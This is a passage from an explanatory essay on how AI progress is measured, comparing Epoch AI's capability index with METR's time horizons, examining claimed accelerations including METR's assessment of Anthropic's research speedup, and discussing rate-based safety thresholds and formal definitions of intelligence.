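A test designer could also choose only benchmarks that fit the Rasch model, so that each step up the scale multiplied the odds of success by the same factor. But the scale would still measure success on those benchmarks, not general capability.

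### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5

One of Epoch AI's results shows why the size of a step matters. When the *Rosetta Stone* paper included models from before 2023, an early GPT-3 model scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The paper says the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though these scores give a ratio of about 1.6. Many people, however, found GPT-5 the less impressive step.

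Epoch AI offers two explanations. OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so users had already seen much of the improvement before GPT-5 came out. The estimates for early models may also be unreliable, because there are only about 100 benchmark results from before 2023. The essay on y-axes argues that no explanation is needed, because the distances come from the modelling assumptions, so there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

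METR's time horizons give a third answer. According to the essay, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, measured in hours, was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. All three measures rank GPT-5 above GPT-4 and GPT-4 above GPT-3, but they give different ratios between the steps, which an interval scale is supposed to settle.

This affects how far to trust Epoch AI's reading of the index. Epoch AI says in its FAQ that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. The GPT comparison is a natural test of that claim, and the index did not match many users' impressions. Those impressions are a weak standard, since they depend on hype and on what people use the models for, but they are relevant because the claim is about impressiveness.

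### One axis or several?

Epoch AI named its second component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 scored lowest. High-scoring models do well on tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company, but worse on vision tests and the hardest maths.

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them together. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

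Forecasters should care whether the general capability behind a composite index is deep or contingent. If it is deep, a model's score should help predict its performance on tasks nobody has tested. If it is contingent, the score is closer to an average of what developers have paid to improve, and the trend will continue only while they can afford to keep improving everything.

The failure of a single axis is clearer when human scores are included. Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's visual puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single ranking can produce both. In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI therefore rebuilt the index with four skill axes and nine groups of human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts.

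| Axis | Typical tests | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
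| Legacy question answering | Older tests that models have mostly saturated | Below every human group, but nobody has run these tests on current models |

Four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one did. But that comparison included the human groups, which are the hardest to fit on one axis, so it is weaker evidence that AI models alone need four. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) considers the stronger doubt that difficulty may work so differently for people and AI that any common scale is "wishful thinking".

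The extra axes also make the estimates less stable. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six for each test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the statistical model gave different axes. The researchers got the runs to agree by assuming that more expert groups of people are at least as good on every skill, and that each new release in a model family is likely to be better than the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed some human groups differently, though the best AI models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence in those runs. The second assumption also limits what the results can show about progress, since it makes improvement in new models part of the method.

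When four numbers describe each model, some pairs of models cannot be ranked overall unless someone chooses weights for the skills. A single axis loses fairly little information for comparing AI models with each other over several years, but a great deal for predicting when AI will match people.

### Tests written for current models

Benchmark designers write tests that distinguish between the models available at the time. The essay on y-axes argues that the ECI's scale therefore changes along with the models it measures.

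The essay uses an obviously flawed scale, a model's rank, to illustrate the problem. If Anthropic released a much better model all at once, the top rank would go up by one, but if it released the same improvement in 100 small steps, the top rank would go up by 100. The scale would partly measure how often companies release models. The ECI avoids this fault, but it depends on benchmarks whose number, subject and sharpness change over time.

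The essay found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, so they separate models of similar ability more sharply. Many of them test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning models that arrived in the same year. The index may therefore have shifted towards the newest models' strengths, which would exaggerate their gains. The essay notes that the same data also fit an explanation without this bias. Most models in the collection are recent, so tests that are too easy or too hard for them get shallow slopes because nearly all the scores are close to 0% or 100%.

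School testing has a similar problem. To measure how much children learn from one year to the next, testers link exams for different ages onto a common scale, a practice called vertical scaling. Depending on the method, the gaps between children can seem to grow or shrink as they get older, and there is little evidence about which result is right. Testers have this problem even though they have far more data than the ECI. They may have hundreds of questions, with thousands of children answering each one, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

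In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Epoch AI tested how much its results depend on the choice of benchmarks by dropping a random part of the collection 100 times and recalculating the speed of progress each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that no small group of tests drives the trend. It can't rule out the collection's tilt toward certain subjects, because a random selection has roughly the same mix.

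*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, uses a different safeguard. It fixes the difficulty and slope of GPQA Diamond, then links newer generations of tests to the older ones in two stages, so that a few results on a new benchmark cannot distort the older part of the scale. The method relies heavily on the fixed tests, so the paper checks those first and repeats the calculation with a different set in case models had seen the questions.

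### What happened to composite indices in other fields

The best-known composite index outside AI is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, called such indices "mashups" because theory and practice give little guidance on how to build them and the producer is free to choose the parts and weights.

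Ravallion's main complaint was that an index contains trade-offs its readers never see. The Human Development Index, for example, implies values for an extra year of life expectancy that few readers would endorse if they saw them. Since 2010 it has been the geometric mean of its three parts. Under the current formula, life expectancy is measured from a minimum of 20 years, and income is measured on a logarithmic scale from $100 a year. In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000 a person, one more year of life expectancy raises the index as much as about $59 of extra income. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $60,000, the equivalent is about $6,750.

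The ECI also has hidden trade-offs, which come from its statistical fit rather than from direct choices by Epoch AI. The fit gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models clearly, so a precise test of an unimportant skill can count for more than a noisy test of an important one.

In 2008 the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a handbook on building composite indicators. It advises builders to start from a theory of what they want to measure, and then to vary the weights and methods to see whether the rankings change. Epoch AI's checks on curves and benchmarks follow the second piece of advice. The first is harder to follow because there is no agreed theory of general capability.

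Engineers have also tried to score machines on many attributes at once. In 1973 Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson, of the research organisation RAND, used statistics to predict an aircraft turbine engine's date from attributes such as thrust, weight, fuel consumption and turbine temperature. An engine built in 1960 with the attributes of a typical 1965 engine would be five years ahead of its time. RAND researchers later applied the idea to fighter aircraft. In the 1980s Devendra Sahal worked on a more general theory, which treated the state of a technology as a distribution of characteristics and measured progress by how that distribution moved.

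Alexander and Nelson's method gives the index a familiar unit, the year. But it can't show whether progress is speeding up, because it fits the engines' attributes to the calendar, so the average engine advances by about one year every year. A claim that one AI model is "a year ahead" of another has the same limitation. It compares the two models using the recent trend, without independently measuring how fast that trend is.

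None of these measures became a Moore's law for its field. RAND used the engine work to help estimate the cost of new engines. The wider study of multi-attribute measures remained a small specialty. The hedonic price index, which also combines many attributes, entered official statistics because its weights come from buyers' spending. The Human Development Index still comes out regularly and draws attention to health and schooling, mostly through rankings of countries.

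### How an index does on the five tests

A composite index's main strength is its long range, because it can keep rising as long as people can write tests that the best models fail.

An index is also harder to game than a single benchmark, because a developer would have to raise scores on many tests. Epoch AI looked for signs of gaming by comparing benchmarks whose results major developers had reported with benchmarks they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but random splits of the tests often produced a gap as large. The comparison is crude, since developers can train for a test without reporting it. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers who optimise for benchmarks can still raise their scores.

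An ECI value is only indirectly linked to practical use. It means little on its own, so Epoch AI publishes charts that convert it into expected scores on each benchmark. Fithian describes the choice of scale as a trade-off. METR ties its scale to human working time, much as the Lexile scale ties reading scores to something outside the test, whereas Epoch AI leaves its scale untied so that it can combine many more benchmarks. The index also leaves out speed and price, which matter to paying users.

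Ratios of ECI scores have no meaning because the index's zero is arbitrary. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a capability score from item response theory as an example of an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful. Differences between ECI scores are meaningful only if the assumed curve is right.

The index does have a unit. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, as estimated with a logistic curve and the current set of benchmarks. These reference points are a convention, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. But physicists can check whether two degrees in different parts of the Celsius scale are equal without relying on the thermometer that measured them. Nobody yet has a way to check whether the step from 110 to 111 on the index equals the step from 150 to 151.

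## Do the measures agree on how fast AI is improving?

Two forecasters can agree on every test result and still disagree about how fast AI is improving. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the models' log-odds of success on a set of tasks are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table gives these results in three forms.

| Year | Log-odds | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
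| 2 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |
| Shape of the trend | steady | slowing | exponential |

Anyone can convert one column into another, so all three contain the same information. No further result on these tasks could show which column gives the true pace.

### One curve on two axes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon rises exponentially. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these are essentially the same trend on two different axes. It plots the share of METR's tasks that each model completes, and the result looks much like a chart of the horizon's logarithm. Each additional 6 percentage points of completed tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so taking an exponential of the share gives nearly the same results as METR's more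 elaborate method.

This happens because METR and Epoch AI use nearly the same formula, and the ability that METR estimates is the logarithm of a horizon. METR also gives every model the whole set of tasks, so we can estimate a model's ability almost fully from the number of tasks it completes, just as teachers can usually grade homework by counting right answers. The count therefore follows the logarithm of the horizon, and when the count grows steadily, the horizon grows exponentially.

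The choice of axis changes how large a single model's advance appears. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes measure capability, that 426-minute increase was a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was 1.3 of the 14.4 since GPT-2's two-second horizon, or about 9%.

The essay on y-axes concedes that this example may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, METR's estimates are very uncertain at that length, and at an 80% success rate the step to Opus 4.6 was only about 40% as large as everything before it. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than everything before it at both success rates. If real work were harder than METR's tasks, and every true horizon were a tenth of METR's figure, the step to Opus 4.6 would still be larger than everything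 before it, at 43 minutes compared with 29.

### Are hours the natural unit?

One reply is that hours, unlike index points, are a real unit. Employers pay for work by the hour, and anyone can describe what changes when a model completes tasks twice as long. METR also found, rather than assumed, that tasks get harder for AI with the logarithm of the time they take humans, a pattern that fits its results reasonably well. If exponential progress seems implausible, our intuitions may be wrong, since our eyes and ears also respond roughly to the logarithm of the intensity of light and sound.

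Against this, the essay on y-axes argues that the exponential may come from the people METR timed, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets steadily harder. An ordinary adult might need weeks for an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers in an afternoon, but few people would call the student a hundred times better at maths. Research on test questions supports this, since response times are roughly log-normal and a given increase in ability divides them by a constant factor. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its outside testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular kind of person.

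Neither side disputes the data, and the better axis depends on the question. Measuring progress in hours helps an employer decide which jobs to hand over to AI, but it is a poor guide to how much the employer gains. While the time horizon rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, the effect METR measured on software developers went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%, with many caveats.

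### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Switching between these axes bends a line gradually, so it can't create a sharp corner. If the speed of improvement suddenly doubles on one smooth scale, it doubles on the same day on every other, because changing scales stretches the improvement just before and just after by the same factor. A sudden change of speed is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a gentle curve, and researchers have reported two such changes.

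The first speedup was in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. *METR Time Horizons* uses this as a check on METR's data, because horizons also began to grow much faster in early 2024.

Epoch AI looked for the change more carefully in April 2026, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of maths tests, and an index it built from results on WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to the early data from each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process.

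For the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The conclusion also held when the researchers filled in values between releases, which keeps a burst of new models from looking like faster progress.

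The bend could still come from the scale if the tests changed at the same time as the models. The essay on y-axes argues this for both charts. For the ECI, it cites the sharper, reasoning-heavy benchmarks introduced from 2024 onward.

METR's test has a similar divide between two kinds of task. The easiest quarter are mostly short, single actions, and most of the rest are jobs with many steps. Long jobs magnify small differences, just as exact scoring does for long answers. Raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on a ten-step job from 35% to 60%. Models that improved steadily at single steps would therefore seem to improve faster once most of their gains came from long jobs. The share of tasks that the best models completed did begin to rise faster at about 25%, where the short tasks run out.

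If that is the cause, the ECI and the time horizon share a distortion, so neither confirms the other. The explanation also fits two details in Epoch AI's results. WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration. The maths index, which includes one older, less sharp test, may show slightly less acceleration than the ECI.

The objection applies more strongly to METR's chart than to the ECI. METR fits one slope to all of a model's results on both short and long tasks. Epoch AI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for sharper tests as long as all the curves have the same shape. The essay on y-axes calls its argument "far from conclusive" because a real acceleration would also fit the data.

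A single unchanged test covering the periods before and after reasoning models would help show whether the acceleration is real. WeirdML comes closest, but Epoch AI had only about a year of its results from before reasoning models. The test also gives models just five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The acceleration, if it is real, may be narrower than it looks, because the three measures that showed it consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers.

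### METR's study of Anthropic

The second sudden change was at a single company, Anthropic, which released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its Mythos model two months later. After these releases, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up. On 5 November 2026, METR published a much fuller answer, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

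METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

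METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

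METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The figure of 1.9 depends on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

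*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, suggests a different explanation. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed none at the time. Anthropic's trend then became about twice as steep in late 2025. So each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and Anthropic's speedup may simply come from large-scale reinforcement learning arriving there a year later. If so, the doubling in pace is a single step that need not lead to another, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could produce further doublings. This explanation would also help account for the figure of 1.4, because an industry-wide baseline already includes OpenAI's faster pace.

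The size of the change also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. METR argues against a jump alone as the explanation.

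Anthropic's staff reported far larger effects. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae reports that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speedup does not carry over to the whole company.

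Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

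METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

### What "twice as fast" assumes

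Even with perfect data, whether progress is "twice as fast" depends on the scale. In the invented example below, a company's models gain 10 index points a year for two years and 20 points in the third. The time horizon doubles every five index points, and the last column gives the models' scores on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1.

| | Index | Time horizon | Score on one benchmark |
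|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | 15 minutes | 27% |
| After year 1 | 140 | 1 hour | 50% |
| After year 2 | 150 | 4 hours | 73% |
| After year 3 | 170 | 64 hours | 95% |
| Gain in year 3 compared with year 2 | 2x | 20x | about 1x |

The pace doubled in all three columns at the moment it changed. The gains over the full year differ because each scale stretches the range from 150 to 170 by a different amount. To measure the change in pace at that moment, METR would need many models released close together around October 2025. Instead it had to compare a year of scores with the earlier trend, so its figure of 1.9 assumes that a point on the index is worth the same for the newest models as for those of 2024.

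Stating the claim in terms of time still relies on the assumption. METR says that Anthropic made about two years of historical progress in one, meaning the old trend would have taken two years to cover the same distance. That holds only if the old trend would have continued in a straight line on this particular axis. On an axis of hours, a straight line through the first two years in the table would gain about 2 hours a year, so the third year would count as 32 years of historical progress.

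### Safety rules that depend on a rate

These distinctions matter because AI companies have written rates of progress into their safety policies. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's threshold as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to be monitoring its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

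In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (quoted by Mowshowitz on his blog, thezvi).

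A threshold of two falls inside almost every range that METR reported, so choices about method can decide whether a company has crossed it.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, as in the Haiku 5.5 document | 1.7x |
| Anthropic's index with newer unreleased models | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same comparison with other developers' models included | 1.4x |
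| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |

If the threshold counts only the part of the speedup that comes from AI, and that part is 80%, a total of 1.9x becomes about 1.7x. The result also depends on the baseline. A company that compared each year with the one before would cross the threshold in the year its pace doubled, then fall back to 1x the next year even though it was still moving at the faster pace.

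Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want a common minimum threshold that outsiders can audit. For cyberattacks, they estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage from each success. Automated AI research has no single path to harm, so they use the rate of progress instead. An auditor would choose a measure of progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. They argue that this rule covers the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

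The expected harm from cyberattacks is hard to estimate, but it can be measured in dollars, which are equal units. The rate of AI progress has no such unit, so a common rule would have to fix the index, the baseline years and the set of models in advance. It would also need to cover unreleased models, since those raised Anthropic's figure. Such a rule would stop a company from choosing the scale after seeing the result, but it would not show that a doubling on the index is a doubling of capability.

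### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims about the pace of AI hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Model A is ahead of model B | Yes |
| The first model at a given level came out in August 2025 | Yes |
| One group of models trails another by three months | Yes |
| One company went from level X to level Y in half the time another took | Yes |
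| Progress doubled in speed at a particular moment | Only if the change of scale is smooth there |
| This year's gain was twice last year's | No |
| Model A is twice as capable as model B | No |

The second, third and fourth claims still hold when the scale is converted, because they are stated in calendar time and use the scale only to determine when one model matches another. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Suppose the leading model first reached 140 on the index in January and an open model first matched it in April. Converting 140 into a time horizon or odds changes neither date, so the gap is still three months.

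A lag in months is less robust when it is calculated from a gap in points. dprkay noticed that two pairs of Anthropic models were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart and converted this into about three weeks of progress, using the recent trend of 29 points a year. At the pre-October 2025 pace of about 15 points a year, the same gap would be nearly six weeks.

Comparing two companies over the same range of levels works because any distortion in the scale affects both equally. Claims of acceleration compare different ranges, so they need a scale with equal steps. The one partial exception is when one range lies inside the other. For example, o3 falls between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 on every scale that keeps their order.

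According to the essay on y-axes, people can often rank gaps without a unit. For example, most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. People can make similar judgments about AI, but only where the gaps are very unequal, and the dispute over 2024 concerns a difference of about a factor of two.

A lag in months also doesn't show how many points behind a group is. If the leaders now improve twice as fast on the index, a three-month lag covers twice as many points as before. The lag stays the same when the index is rescaled, but it can change with the test. An open model could trail by three months in mathematics and by a year in office work, because the two tests may rank the models differently.

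## Could there be a single natural metric, and do forecasters need one?

Nobody can yet check whether equal steps on a scale of AI capability represent equal increases in capability. Thermometer makers once had the same problem with degrees, and physicists eventually solved it. Some researchers hope that AI measurement will develop similarly. Others have proposed definitions of intelligence that would already supply the right quantity, and sceptics doubt that such a quantity exists.

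### Thermometers before a theory of heat

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares today's measures of AI to early thermometers, drawing on *Inventing Temperature*, a 2004 book by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang. Early makers marked the height of the liquid in melting ice and in boiling water, then divided the distance between the marks into equal steps. This works only if the liquid expands evenly, and different liquids gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read about 44 and a water one about 26. They agreed at 0 and 100 only because their makers had set those points. Finding out which liquid expanded evenly would have required a thermometer that was already accurate.

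In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to reject bad thermometers without a theory. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air. Regnault therefore preferred air, though he could not prove that it expands evenly.

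The theory came from the study of engines. In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that all ideal heat engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, whatever substance they use. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used this result to define temperature without referring to any particular substance. In the definition he reached in the 1850s, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the higher one to the heat it gives out at the lower one. If the engine takes in 373 joules at the boiling point of water and gives out 273 at the freezing point, the first temperature is 1.37 times the second. Physicists could then calculate how far a real gas departs from the ideal and correct their thermometers. This was more than a century after Fahrenheit and Celsius published their scales.

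A comparable theory of AI capability would have to provide:

- a quantity that doesn't depend on any particular benchmark, just as Carnot's result doesn't depend on the substance in the engine
- an explanation of how that quantity produces test scores, so that testers could correct the errors of each benchmark
- a way to compare steps at different levels without assuming the shape of a curve
- a true zero, if forecasters want to say that capability has doubled.

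Epoch AI did something like Regnault's test when it left out random parts of its benchmark collection, recalculated the pace of progress, and got broadly similar results. Like Regnault's test, this check can't show that the steps on a scale are equal, because a method can give consistent results even when they aren't.

The essay on y-axes gives some reasons to hope for a natural metric. The scaling laws for prediction loss are close to lawlike, and effective compute might play a role like that of Carnot's engine in thermodynamics. Researchers may also learn to break paid work down into elementary actions and study those. Experiments are easier on AI models than on people, since a model doesn't get tired and a researcher can reset it or remove parts of it.

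The essay also explains why the analogy may fail. People roughly agreed about what was hotter before they had thermometers, but they disagree sharply about how capable AI is. Most materials expand almost evenly as they warm, so early thermometers mostly needed small corrections. But one measure of AI rises in a straight line while another rises exponentially. AI also has few fixed points like boiling water, and people keep designing new benchmarks around the latest models.

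### Intelligence by definition

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure in 2007 that they called universal intelligence. They imagine an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards, which might be a game, a maze or any other situation that a computer program could simulate. The agent's score is its expected reward in every such environment, with more weight on simpler ones:

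intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The definition covers every kind of task without anyone having to choose benchmarks or their weights.

Nobody can calculate this score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable. To prove that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one, including programs that are still running. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure by sampling short random programs in a very simple programming language.

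The choice of programming language is also the main objection to the definition. The language determines the weights, because a program that is short in one language can be long in another. Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, showed in 2015 that this makes the measure entirely subjective, because a suitable choice of language can give almost any agent a high or low score. The score also has a maximum, because the rewards and weights are bounded, and so could not keep doubling as transistor counts did.

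François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. In his formula, a system gets more credit for skill at tasks unlike those it has seen, and less credit the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10,000, the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. His ARC-AGI puzzles apply this idea by giving the solver only a few examples of each puzzle and assuming only basic knowledge, such as how to count objects.

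Chollet's definition is useful for judging how close AI is to learning like a person, but a forecaster who wants to know what work AI will do needs a different measure. A developer can train a model on trillions of tokens once and then run thousands of copies of it. Employers care how well those copies do the job, even if the model learned it inefficiently.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and hearing, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built from a century of research on human test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%.

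A score of 100% has a clear meaning on this scale, but the scores below it are harder to interpret. Psychologists identified these abilities from how people's test scores vary together, and AI models need not follow the same pattern. The equal weights are also a choice. A model that went from no ability to full marks in hearing would gain as many points as one that did the same in mathematics, but the psychological theory doesn't imply that these are equal amounts of progress.

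### The size of musicianship

The essay on y-axes lists musicianship, a happy marriage and democracy among the things that have no good y-axis. A concert pianist is clearly a better musician than a beginner. But one professional may sight-read brilliantly and improvise badly while another does the reverse, and it makes no sense to ask whether the first is 1.3 times as musical as the second. Defining musicianship as the speed at which someone can play notes would give you a ratio scale, but it would be a terrible definition.

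On this view, "AI capability" refers to many abilities that improve at different rates, so it is a mistake to ask how large it is. People tend to call AI's abilities uneven because they compare them with human abilities. The essay suggests that a scientist who was a bat might be astonished by how well humans see and appalled by how poorly they use sonar.

The strongest evidence against this view is that models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated, but this doesn't prove that there is one thing to measure. Truong and Koyejo explain that statisticians can interpret such scores in several ways. A reported reasoning ability of 2.3 could be the average score a model would get over many equivalent tests, or the strength of a hidden ability that produces its answers. In what psychologists call a network model, there is no hidden ability, and the number only summarises the result of skills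 affecting each other directly. The available data often can't show which interpretation is right.

The essay does not claim that there is nothing behind the measures. If capability were only a label for whatever we choose to measure, no measure could be a bad one, yet playing speed is a bad measure of musicianship. Measurement can also improve a vague idea. Someone who thought of human intelligence as many separate talents might change their mind after seeing how strongly results on different tests correlate. Football analysts keep finding statistics that predict wins better, even though they have no scale of footballing ability.

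### Forecasting with several measures

None of these proposals gives forecasters a number they can use today, so forecasters use several imperfect ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach and say that combining many signals matters more than finding a definitive metric. They suggest tracking time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and AI researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They also advise governments to decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. These recommendations are untested judgements, and the researchers say that language models wrote most of their report's first draft under human direction.

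The AI Futures Project's forecasts show why a forecaster might want more than one metric. According to the essay on y-axes, the project has extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to lengths of roughly 3 to 125 years. Going from 3 to 125 years takes about 5.4 doublings, which adds nearly two years to a forecast if the horizon doubles every four months and more than three years if it doubles every seven. The project uses revenue as a separate check on such dates.

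Using several measures improves a forecast only if their errors differ. Suppose two methods each predict when AI will reach some level, and each is typically off by two years. If their errors are independent, the average of the two predictions is typically off by about 1.4 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is still typically off by about 1.9 years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon may share a distortion from 2024, so their agreement could be weaker evidence than it appears.

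The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, mostly asks about named measures and dated events. Its questions have covered the best score on FrontierMath by a given year, the share of US electricity that AI will use, and whether AI will help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Forecasters can answer these questions without agreeing on what capability is, and the institute can later check who was right. The wording still has to be exact. For example, Epoch AI has corrected FrontierMath since its launch, so a question about the best score should name the version.

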